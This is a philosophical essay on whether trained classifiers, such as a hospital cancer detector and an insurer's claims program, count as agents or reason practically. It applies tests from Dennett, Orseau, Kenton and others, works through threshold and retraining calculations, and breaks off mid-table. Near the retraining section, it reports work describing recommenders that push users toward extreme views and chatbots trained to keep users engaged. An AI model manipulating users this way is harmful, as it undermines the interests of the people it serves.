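Training repeatedly corrects the classifier's function, but the direction of fit depends on which system we consider. When a score does not match a label, the training program changes the function, much as a detective recording a shopper's purchases corrects his list when it does not match the basket. For the training program itself, though, the function is more like the shopper's basket, because it has to change until the error is low. If anything here has low error as a goal, it is the training program.

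The frozen classifier usually contains neither the loss nor the labels, and we could not always tell from it which loss it was supposedly trying to reduce. For example, log loss and squared error are both lowest when *s* = *q*, so in the ideal case they lead to the same scores.

Goals can outlast the process that instilled them. A woman whose parents trained her to be polite still aims to be polite decades later, and her upbringing still affects how she responds to her lapses. She winces when she has interrupted someone, and she apologises. A classifier's training leaves behind a function that mostly gives good scores but does nothing about the bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifier has a goal.

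### The threshold

The threshold is a more promising candidate, because it affects what the program does now. It also has a close connection with what people care about. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has cancer, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct results cost nothing. If the program flags the scan, it makes a mistake only when the patient is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>. If it doesn't flag the scan, the expected cost is *p* *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

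(1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* *C*<sub>FN</sub>,

and rearranging this gives the rule: flag when

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

Suppose the hospital rates the harm of a false alarm at 20 and the harm of a miss at 100, on a scale of its choosing. The threshold is then 20/120, or 1/6. The woman's scan scored 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the program does not flag it. This choice has the lower expected harm, because not flagging has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and flagging has one of 0.9 × 20 = 18.

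Now suppose the hospital decides that it has underestimated how bad a missed cancer is, and raises that cost to 380. The threshold falls to 20/400, or 0.05. For the same scan, the expected cost is now 38 for not flagging it and 18 for flagging it, so the program flags it, even though the model and the score haven't changed.

The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. If a score of 0.10 corresponds to a 0.1 per cent chance of cancer, as it did at the hospital where cancer was rare, the program should not flag the scan at either threshold. The rule therefore does not apply directly to a face-matching score, which measures similarity. For the insurer, a false alarm means denying a claim that the policy covers. If it used this rule to set its threshold of 0.75, it must count such a denial as three times as bad as paying a claim that the policy does not cover.

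The example shows that the goal isn't in the score, but not that it belongs to the hospital, even though the program's output changed when the hospital changed its mind. Two people can agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of rain but disagree about taking an umbrella, because one is wearing suede shoes and minds getting wet more. The weight given to each kind of error plays a similar part here.

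But the example does not show whose goal it is. If a doctor gives a patient a drug that makes him hungry, the patient will walk to the fridge even though his beliefs about its contents haven't changed. The hunger is still his, although the doctor caused it. Similarly, the threshold could be a motivational state of the larger system, which consists of the function and the threshold, even though the hospital can set it. We need a reason to think that it is or isn't one.

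Ward supplies a useful test, although she doesn't discuss classifiers. She says that a "directive" state, which shapes what a system does, represents an outcome to bring about only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash she has. A nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract has only one way of doing so. Ward calls such a state a trigger and says it represents nothing.

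The threshold satisfies one part of Ward's account, that small changes in the state should make small changes in the outcome. Lowering it from 0.06 to 0.05 adds a few more flags. But it looks like a trigger, because it can contribute to finding a cancer only by letting a flag through. If the radiologist overlooks the flag, the threshold doesn't lead the program to try a louder alert or a telephone call.

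An opponent could count outlining one region and outlining another as different behaviours. Ward faces the same difficulty with the heart, since beating at 80 beats a minute and beating at 90 could also count as different behaviours. She suggests that what counts as a different behaviour might depend on the context of explanation, or on the part of the system that uses the state, but she admits that both suggestions have problems. She also accepts that her view is revisionary, since neuroscientists often speak of motor commands in cases that would fail her test. Köhler's functionalism does not obviously commit him to anything so strict. Still, the contrast with AlphaGo Zero is clear, because that program plays different moves against different opponents and wins in many ways.

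### Whose goal it is

That leaves the deployer's purpose, such as finding cancers early or paying fewer invalid claims. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that such human purposes are part of what constitutes agency in AI. Engineers sometimes call a machine autonomous simply because it runs without intervention, but in a more demanding sense an autonomous system pursues goals under varying conditions, or even sets them. Popa argues that people set these goals through research and design, and that any goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals that help it achieve what its designers wanted.

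Popa then adopts an account of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues that closely matches Longin's loose definition and, like it, requires a goal or norm. She thinks some AI systems qualify, and that they don't need mental representations to do so. They behave as if they were following a goal, but the goal belongs to the people behind their design. She thinks animals are different because we can explain their goals by survival and reproduction, even if they cannot represent those goals.

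Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk that the user will harm herself, and advises her accordingly. In the terms used above, it has a low threshold, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Popa argues that the workings of the software cannot fully explain this caution. It makes sense only given a further goal, set by the designers, that people in distress should seek help.

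This is persuasive about the example, but one can object to the general claim about whose goal it is, because people can give an agent a goal that then becomes the agent's own. Köhler, writing before Popa, treats drug-sniffing dogs as minimal agents even though people use them as instruments. Customs officers want to stop smuggling. The dog knows nothing about smuggling, but it wants to find the smell that a trainer has taught it to search for. If the suitcase is on a high shelf, the dog jumps up or barks. It would search just as keenly if its handler were a corrupt officer who meant to keep the drugs.

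Popa could answer that the dog wanted things before the trainer arrived. The trainer attached the search to an existing love of food or play, whereas the designers of a classifier had no such wants to build on. This difference is real, but it may not help her. She says that even artificial organisms able to reproduce would have goals that derive from a research project. People have long bred dogs for their own purposes, so by that reasoning much of what a working spaniel wants would derive from its breeders' purposes.

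The disagreement may depend on what makes a goal one's own. Popa grants that machines can follow goals, but says that setting goals and building them into designs is specifically human. If a goal is mine only when I set it, a trained dog that searches is not pursuing its own goal, and neither are people in much of what they do at work. If it is enough that a state in me keeps directing my behaviour towards some result, the dog has its own goal, whoever put it there. Köhler's conditions require only that a motivational state direct behaviour in this way, and include nothing about where that state came from.

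So Popa is probably right about the frozen classifier, but there is a better reason than the fact that people set its goal, which is that nothing in the program distinguishes one purpose from another. A hospital might choose a threshold of 0.05 because it thinks a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, because its lawyers are nervous, or because it has enough radiologists to look at that many flags. The program behaves identically in each case, so one has to ask the hospital what the flags are for.

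We can learn a good deal about what the dog is after without asking the handler. If we give the dog the ball before the search and it loses interest in the suitcases, it was probably after the ball. No comparable experiment works on the detector. If somebody reruns the woman's old scan after a surgeon has removed the tumour, the program flags it exactly as it did the first time.

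## Tests that separate agents from devices

Giving the dog its ball before the search is an informal test of agency, in which we change something the animal may care about and see whether it behaves differently. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more general tests that don't start from Köhler's conditions. This section applies each of them to three systems: a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room falls below 20 degrees, the frozen cancer detector, and AlphaGo Zero after training. The detector does worse than the thermostat on several of the tests, although most people would probably rank the thermostat last and the Go program first.

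### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Under Dennett's test, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well enough to be worth doing. He calls this treatment the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes it works out what the system ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts what the system will do from its material and the laws of physics.

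The Go program passes easily. Nobody can predict its moves by multiplying out millions of weights by hand, but a player who assumes it wants to win can predict that it will rescue a large group of stones if it can. Even a beginner who can't guess any of its moves can predict that she will lose.

The thermostat is a borderline case. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, or that a switch closes below 20 degrees. Either description lets us predict with little effort that the heater will come on.

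Attributing beliefs and desires to the detector adds very little. "It wants to find cancer and believes this region is malignant" does predict that the program will outline the region, but outlining is all the program does with any region it "believes" to be malignant. The stance can also produce wrong predictions. Suppose a network uses the metal tokens in X-rays as a clue, as Zech and colleagues' networks may have done. A doctor who used that clue would drop it after moving to a hospital where it didn't help. Anyone who expected the same of the frozen network would be wrong, and could predict its output better by asking what it had learned in training.

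"Predicts it better" is vague, though, because it depends on who is predicting. A being with enough computing power could predict the Go program's moves from its weights, without needing to attribute desires to it.

### Comparing agent models with device models

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees only a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*. A device model gives the outputs directly as a function of the inputs. An agent model names a goal and works out which outputs would best achieve it. The observer considers many models of each kind and takes weighted averages:

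*M*<sub>device</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w*<sub>*d*</sub> *d*(*y* | *x*)

*M*<sub>agent</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Here *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that device *d* would produce those outputs, and π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an agent with goal *u* would. The weights *w* add up to one in each line, and in the most general version shorter descriptions get more weight. The agents are allowed to blunder: each takes a best action most of the time and some other action with a small probability. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

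*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compared how well agent models and device models predicted the path of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models chose each move using only the square in front and the previous move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test classified it as almost certainly a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models gave its path about 940 times the probability that the device models did. The test still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle moved at random, the test gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device.

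In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test classified it as an agent only if the agent models allowed for a change of target, and otherwise as a device. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

They report that Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They put it on a "knife edge" because describing it as a mechanism is about as simple as describing it by its goal. They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can pick good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but its goal can be stated in a few words, so there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance towards even a purely reactive system.

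By this measure the cancer detector is probably a device, because an agent model of it would contain something like the device model plus a goal. The detector too is a huge list of weights, and "it wants to outline the cancers" is a short description only because English has the word "cancer". An agent model needs a function that says which outputs are better than others. For Go, the rules of the game provide one, and they fit on a page. For scans, the function has to rate an outline around malignant tissue above one around healthy tissue, so it has to tell the two apart from pixels, which is what the detector itself does. We could put biopsy results into the model of the environment and have the goal refer to those, but then that model would have to relate pixels to biopsies, and it would be about as long.

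### Changing what the outputs do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. Their test is therefore whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

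They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now change *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that discovers this over repeated trials will start going left. It will also switch if *q* stays at 0.9 and the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25.

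Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse adapts because of the effects of its choice. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer change what it chooses.

A thermostat alone fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, as an agent, but say the resulting policy generally isn't one once it is no longer updated.

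The cancer detector fails for the same reason. If the hospital changed its display so that an outline meant "safe to ignore", the detector would still outline tumours, and radiologists would skip them. AlphaGo Zero does only a little better. If a new rule awarded the game to the loser, its frozen network would keep recommending the old winning moves. Its search might adjust near the end of a game, where it reaches finished positions, if someone had updated the rule in the program.

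On Köhler's account, by contrast, the trained Go program is likely an agent. Köhler asks whether a system corrects mismatches as they arise. Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would find another way to correct them if its usual way stopped working. The thermostat corrects mismatches in a small way but wouldn't find another way to do so, and the detector does neither. Kenton and colleagues' causal test seems too strict as a definition of a minimal agent, because much instinctive animal behavior fails it. A moth keeps circling a lamp although this gets it nowhere, and evolution would have to change that behavior, just as designers would have to change a device's. Still, passing the test is good evidence that a system has a goal.

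### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a system must meet three conditions to count as an agent. It must be *interactive*, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other; *autonomous*, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside; and *adaptable*, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

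A simple thermostat is interactive, but it acts only in response to the temperature and always follows the same rule. The frozen detector is minimally interactive, since it takes in scans and produces outlines, but it does nothing between scans and never changes its rule. AlphaGo Zero was interactive, autonomous and adaptable while it was learning. After training, it keeps some autonomy because its search passes through thousands of internal states before it makes a move, but it is no longer adaptable.

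A classifier can be part of a larger system that has a stronger claim to agency than the classifier alone. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, describes a neural network that researchers propose to use in quantum computers, where noise easily ruins a calculation. The network has to recognise errors in a noisy signal and correct them immediately, while the experiment is running. So far it has worked only in simulations. Van Lier contrasts such systems with passive instruments like microscopes, because the systems both observe and intervene by themselves.

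Floridi and Sanders apply their criteria relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. Someone who sees only the moves of a learning Go program will say that experience changes its rules, while a programmer reading the code might say that it follows one unchanging rule for adjusting numbers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly concludes from results in reinforcement learning that whether a system has agency depends on other commitments the observer has to make first. Some answers are still better than others. Once we have decided to talk about the frozen detector, for example, it is wrong to call it adaptable.

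The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre uses a related list, summarised in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a May 2026 symposium. He keeps interactivity and adaptability but requires self-directedness, the pursuit of one's own ends. He thinks current AI agents have the first two and lack the third, because people assign their goals. This test depends on what makes a goal one's own, and the trained dog might fail it too.

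### Learning from the effects of one's outputs

A system can be adaptable without learning from what its outputs achieve. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks such learning matters for agency, and Dung builds on his work in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Butlin's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an output, gets a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more total reward. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as the part of AI most concerned with building agents.

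Because the program has to maximize its total reward, not just the next one, it has to learn to do things that are worth nothing in themselves but lead to reward later. AlphaGo Zero got its reward only at the end of a game, so it had to learn to value a sacrifice on move 40 that would win the game on move 200. Butlin calls this a sensitivity to instrumental value. Dung counts it as a minimal form of planning, as long as the system learned it and it wasn't built in.

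A classifier trained on fixed labels has no opportunity to learn to use its outputs as a means to an end. Every training example comes with the right answer, and its output for one scan doesn't affect the next scan.

Butlin also distinguishes two kinds of control. In *habitual* control, a system has learned which actions tend to pay in which situations. In *goal-directed* control, it represents separately what each action would lead to and how good that would be, and then chooses the best. Psychologists tell these apart with something like the ball test: once a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they put it off the food. A rat that presses out of habit carries on, and one that presses for the sake of the food slows down. AlphaGo Zero's search is at least partly of the second kind, since it looks at where moves lead and rates the results. (Butlin argues that systems with this sort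 of control even act for reasons.)

Learning from effects matters because those effects then help explain what the system does. A baby who has learned that crying brings a parent cries partly for that reason. The Go program's moves likewise depend partly on what similar moves led to in earlier games. The detector's outlines depend heavily on pathologists' reports, but not on the effects of any earlier outlines.

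### Retraining on data the program has altered

However, deployers often retrain their classifiers, and by then the old outputs may have affected the new data. Suppose the insurer retrains its claims program every year on the staff's latest decisions. Without the program, the staff would deny 70 per cent of claims of a certain type. In half of these cases, they are too busy to assess the claim themselves and follow the program, whose threshold is still 0.75.

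If the program marks these claims, the staff deny 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 of them. If it doesn't, they deny 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Retraining sets the next score to the fraction the staff denied, so a first score of 0.76 becomes 0.85, a first score of 0.74 becomes 0.35, and both stay there. The gap between them grows from two points in the first year to fifty in the second, and both scores are perfectly calibrated from then on.

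Considered together with its retraining, the program seems to satisfy the causal test. It learns from data that its own outputs helped to produce, and it would learn something different if the staff reacted differently. For instance, if they stopped deferring to it, the score would settle at 0.70.

But consider the further check that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse. Suppose the staff never see the program's recommendations, so that its outputs have no effect on their decisions. If the staff now become stricter, retraining will still raise the score. The mouse would have stopped adapting at this point, because its choices no longer made any difference. The program keeps adapting because it is following the staff's decisions, whether or not it influences them. (If we include the program's error in the causal model, the retraining process does come out as an agent that aims at low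 error. That was already true with fixed labels, so the feedback hasn't added it.)

The process also doesn't seem to use its influence even to reduce error. The staff's decisions are easier to predict when nearly all of them go the same way. Using the log loss from before, with natural logarithms, the average loss is about 0.42 when they deny 85 per cent of the claims and 0.65 when they deny 35 per cent. A process that aimed at low error over the years would raise a first score of 0.74 to 0.76 to make later decisions easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't do this, because it fits the labels it has without considering how a different score would have changed them. So the feedback changes the program's predictions, sometimes drastically, but it doesn't give the program a goal.

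Feedback can do more when a program chooses its outputs for their expected results. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content and may push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users click more predictably. Other researchers had proposed training it on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past users' data, so the predictions already reflect how people change in response to recommendations, and the system will adapt to this. They conclude that it may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Unlike the recommender, which picks an item for the clicks that should follow, the claims program doesn't pick a score for what the staff will do with it. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) counts chatbots as agents on similar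 grounds, since companies gradually train them on users' approval to keep users engaged.

An insurer could also retrain several versions of its program and keep whichever pays out least. In that case the insurer, rather than the program, is selecting outputs for their effects.

### Degrees of agency

Dung prefers to avoid a yes-or-no answer and describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness; autonomy, which includes starting to act without a prompt; efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help; planning; and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. A system can be high on one and low on another. On his account, "A is more of an agent than B" is strictly true only if A is at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one.

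The concept of efficacy helps describe what deployers change when they let a classifier's output trigger actions. Dung says that a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it merely presents information and a person then acts on it, as with the hospital's detector. If the insurer lets its program send denial letters under staff supervision, the program gains some efficacy, even though its scores are the same and it is no better at planning.

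Dung thinks that a system with no goal-directedness can't score on the other dimensions. By Dennett's standard, which he uses, a chess engine has goals but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't continually seek out or maintain any state. The cancer detector looks much more like the calculator. However, Dung also says that we can best predict large language models by attributing to them the goal of accurate text prediction. If so, it is hard to see why accurate detection can't be the detector's goal, since one program gives probabilities for the next word and the other for cancer. His reason for excluding the calculator also seems to exclude both the language model and the detector.

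In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes a system by its whole profile across eight dimensions. His example is a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, with users' watching time as the reward. He rates it high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, fairly high on learning and flexibility, low on autonomy and coherence over time, and very low on having a body and reflecting on its own goals. Yet people recognise agents largely by their bodies, by movement that starts from within and by their persistence over time. A system can therefore process information in a sophisticated, goal-directed way and show few outward signs of being an agent.

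Crook thinks this is dangerous. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path, but somebody who opens a video app for five minutes takes no such precautions and may still be watching an hour later. He admits that the weakest step in his argument is the claim that people would be harmed less if they recognised the program as an agent. His evidence, which he calls merely suggestive, is that people respond differently to a system when researchers describe it in different terms.

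Like the recommender, classifiers lack outward signs of agency; a person walking past a police camera sees only a camera. It is less clear that classifiers are as goal-directed as the recommender. Crook rates the recommender high on goal-directedness because its developers trained it to maximise a definite quantity, and one could say the same of any classifier. But he defines goal-directedness as reliably bringing about particular states of affairs in varied contexts, and a detector that no longer learns brings about hardly anything.

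Dung and Crook are right that "agent or not?" is often a poor question about a complicated system. But treating agency as a matter of degree does little to settle disagreements about a simple classifier. People who disagreed about whether the detector is an agent will now disagree about whether its goal-directedness is zero or slightly more than zero, and on Dung's account everything else depends on that.

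### Thermostats, companies and consciousness

Critics usually object that undemanding definitions of "agent" include thermostats. A thermostat arguably satisfies List and Pettit's conditions, since it registers the room's temperature, has a target temperature, and switches on the heater when the room is too cold. *Validity Is What You Need* mentions an even looser definition, on which anything that does anything is an agent. If "agent" means so little, a rejected claimant learns nothing from being told that the insurer's program is one.

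Some writers respond by setting stricter requirements for agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* grants that the thermostat has a minimal goal in its set point, but excludes it because it only compares two temperatures and never evaluates what the difference means in the situation. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires deliberation with a model of the world, and regards thermostats as agents only in a broad, metaphorical sense. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) instead leaves open whether thermostats are true agents, and argues that we still need a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as if it were one.

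Köhler could also reply that counting thermostats as agents does no harm, because a minimal agent isn't morally responsible for anything. That is a fair reply about blame, but it makes his claim that AI systems are agents less interesting.

None of these replies gives much support for calling the cancer detector an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback because the thermostat senses the effect of its own switching. It turns the heater on, and when the room warms up, it turns the heater off. The detector doesn't sense any effect of the outlines it draws, so a test loose enough to count the thermostat as an agent could still exclude the detector.

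At the other extreme, some philosophers require an agent to be conscious. This would presumably exclude an insurance company, even though it sets targets, changes its policies and breaks contracts, and people sue it for doing so. One can reasonably hold that only its employees act, but that view rules out the group agents for which List and Pettit designed their conditions. Dogs are probably conscious and so would pass, but it is unclear whether bees would. Requiring agents to reflect on their reasons would also exclude dogs and toddlers. Van Lier explains that scholars looked for simpler notions of agency because they wanted to include animals, groups, legal persons and robots.

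Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency for two reasons. Consciousness is so hard to investigate that, if agency required it, we would seldom know what was an agent. He also wants the concept of agency to explain things that the concept of consciousness doesn't. The first reason needn't persuade someone who thinks agents must be conscious. It is often hard to tell whether an animal is in pain, but we don't redefine pain as something easier to detect. The second reason is stronger, because we can explain much of what companies and Go programs do by their goals without settling whether they feel anything. Dung leaves open whether a system could in fact fully have every kind of agency without being conscious.

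Other demanding tests don't mention consciousness. At the symposium that Facal reports on, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, even if they sound as if they do. Xabier Barandiaran said that an agent must maintain itself and that outcomes must matter to it, and suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency. A cancer detector would fail both of his conditions, because the hospital's technicians keep it running and a missed tumour doesn't matter to it.

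Jeff Sebo, another speaker, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose aims also come partly from biology and upbringing. He distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency, and recommended asking which capacities matter for the moral question at hand. Even minimal agency, in his account, involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. The frozen detector would not meet that standard, whatever we decided about consciousness.

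## Whether reaching a diagnosis is practical reasoning

A programmer could easily change a cancer detector's output from "malignant" to "refer this patient". It would be odd if the new wording alone made the detector's reasoning practical, even though it reads like a conclusion about what to do. Aristotle, Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman each suggest something else that might make reasoning practical.

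### Conclusions that are actions

In *De Motu Animalium*, chapter 7, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to movement and sometimes doesn't. He says that when people reason about science, two premises together lead to a truth, but when they reason about what to do, the conclusion is itself an action, provided nothing prevents it. For example, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. If making a coat requires something else first, he begins with that.

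Aristotle described how two premises lead to action, one about what is good and the other about what is possible. In his shortest example, appetite supplies "I want to drink", perception supplies "this is drink", and the animal drinks at once. Philosophers call this pattern the practical syllogism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) points out that Aristotle didn't. On that entry's reading, he was explaining how perceiving something desired sets an animal moving, not how people weigh their reasons, and he meant the explanation to cover insects as well as people.

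A cancer detector supplies at most the premise about what is possible. Its output, "this is a tumour", corresponds to "this is drink", and somebody who wants tumours treated can combine it with that want and act. Practical reasoning needs both, and we have already seen how hard it is to find a want in the frozen program.

Modern philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a narrow view on which it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, a broader view on which it ends in an intention, and a still broader one, close to Aristotle's, on which it can end in an action. If a woman judges that she should go back to her conference paper but reads her mystery novel for another hour, then on the narrow view she has finished reasoning and failed to follow it, while on the broader views she never reached the conclusion.

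The entry argues that all sides should accept that practical reason involves some capacity to change one's intentions. A program with no intentions to change would fail that condition even if it printed "this patient ought to be referred". This would hold even on the narrow view, which seems most favorable to such a program because the sentence has the right content.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

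According to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional if we can ask the person "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, explains that the question still applies when the answer is "no particular reason", but not in other cases. A man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer, can't tell us why he is spraying grass killer, because he doesn't know he is. The jerk a body gives on falling asleep isn't intentional either.

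The question "Why?" also fails to apply if the answer gives evidence that the person will act. Suppose a woman says she will go for a run this evening, and we ask why. If she answers "I always do on Tuesdays", she has given evidence that she will run, so her remark was a prediction. Her remark expressed an intention if she instead gives a reason for running, such as "it clears my head".

We can ask the same question about the output "refer this patient". Developers sometimes attach an explanation to such an output, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the score. The map might highlight a patch with a ragged edge, which is a reason to believe that the region is malignant. By Anscombe's test, the output is therefore a prediction, even though it is worded as an instruction. "Because an early biopsy might save her life" would give a reason for acting, but we would have to get that answer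 from the hospital.

When we ask why a person is doing something, the answers form a chain. A radiologist might say that she is picking up the telephone to call a patient back, that she is calling the patient back to take a biopsy, and that she wants the biopsy to find out whether the lump is cancer, so that treatment can start in time. Thompson notes that she reasons in the reverse order, from timely treatment back to the telephone. According to Frey (2023), the practical syllogism represents the order of means and ends, which makes the action the kind of event it is, rather than just a woman lifting a receiver.

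Anscombe also objected that people commonly take practical reasoning to be ordinary reasoning that happens to conclude with "I ought to do such-and-such" (quoted in Small 2022, *The Practicality of Practical Inference*). Her objection bears directly on programs that print advice. In *Intention* she held that practical reasoning differs in its form, and in a later essay that it differs in the use it makes of its premises. Small thinks the use explains the form. The same premises can have different uses. Someone could use "This train gets to Leeds at nine, and the meeting starts at half past" to predict whether a colleague will be on time, and the colleague could use it to choose a train. Similarly, an epidemiologist and a surgeon can start from the same 20 per cent chance of disease, but perhaps only the surgeon is working out what to do.

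Anscombe's account also makes it harder to settle the question by looking inside a machine. For Davidson, a reason is a kind of cause, so an engineer might in principle find it there. Anscombe denied that reasons are causes and that calling an action intentional refers to any extra feature the action has when it is done. Someone who agrees with her would study how the machine's output fits into a wider pattern of means and ends.

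### Intentions that settle what to do

Bratman adds that practical reasoning leaves the reasoner with an intention. A woman who merely wants to read a certain book today may still wonder whether to read it. Once she intends to, she has settled that question and now has to work out how to get the book.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for a machine. A means-end reasoner takes an unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it, such as going to the library or the bookshop. Another component proposes options when circumstances change. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, unless an option meets a condition for reconsidering those plans. The machine then weighs the remaining options and forms an intention, which joins the plan and limits what it considers next. The design is meant to save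 time, because the world may change while an agent is still thinking.

The 1988 design doesn't specify how deliberation works. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani assumes for the purposes of his paper that deliberation is a calculation of expected value. On this approach, then, a calculation can count as practical reasoning, depending on what its result is used to do.

On Bratman's account of intention, a hospital's scheduling software could be closer to practical reasoning than its most sophisticated image reader. Suppose a doctor decides on Monday to do a biopsy on Thursday. Her intention leads her to book a room and tell the patient to stop taking blood thinners. She doesn't reconsider the biopsy every time she sees the file, and if the room floods she finds another. An ordinary detector that prints "refer this patient" does none of this, and keeps no record that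 there is a referral to arrange. An appointments program, however, might hold each referral open, try a second clinic when the first is full, and reject any booking that clashes with the patient's surgery. Such a program has a state that functions in many ways like an intention, although it contains no information about cancer.

### The same prediction with a different label

A biopsy can show that the output "this lesion is malignant" was false. The output "refer this patient" is neither true nor false, though it can be bad advice. "Deny this claim" is also only advice if a member of staff reads it and decides. But if the program sends the denial letter itself, the insurer has thereby denied the claim, even if by mistake, whereas no output could make a lesion malignant.

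The outputs do different things, but it doesn't follow that different kinds of reasoning produced them. Suppose the detector prints "malignant" whenever the score is above 1/6, and the programmer changes the word to "refer". The program still computes the same score from the same pixels and compares it with the same threshold. Similarly, a red traffic light instructs drivers to stop without working out what they should do.

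The staff who chose the threshold did reason practically. They weighed missed cancers against needless biopsies and adopted a policy of referring everyone above 1/6. The program applies that policy to patients they will never meet. A doctor who sees "refer" instead of "malignant" may well think less about whether to refer, so the new label can shift practical reasoning from her to the staff who set the policy, but not to the program.

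Training the detector on past referrals wouldn't help. Like the insurer's program, which learned from the staff's old denials, it would only predict what people had usually decided.

Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, thinks inference works the same way in theoretical and practical reasoning. In her view, reasoning is practical because its point comes from a goal the reasoner wants to realise, its premises show what is good about the action, and its conclusion is an action or a decision. The relabelled detector fails this test because nothing in it concerns what is good about referring anyone. A program that represented the harm of a missed disease, and used it to compare several things it could do next, would come closer to practical reasoning.

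### What a test is worth

A system that chooses the next test partly determines what it will find out, whereas a detector labels whatever image it receives. Chai and Railton say that acting on expectations is always a form of experimentation, because the result can contradict the expectations. They also call inquiry itself a form of agency.

Suppose a patient has a 0.2 chance of having a disease. On the hospital's scale of harm, leaving the disease untreated counts as 100 and treating a healthy person counts as 20. If the doctor treats at once, there is a 0.8 chance that the patient is healthy, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 20 = 16. If she does nothing, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so without more information she should treat.

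She could first order a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, meaning it correctly identifies 90 per cent of people with the disease and 90 per cent of people without it. She would then treat only if the result was positive.

| Patient | Result | Probability | What she does | Cost | Probability × cost |
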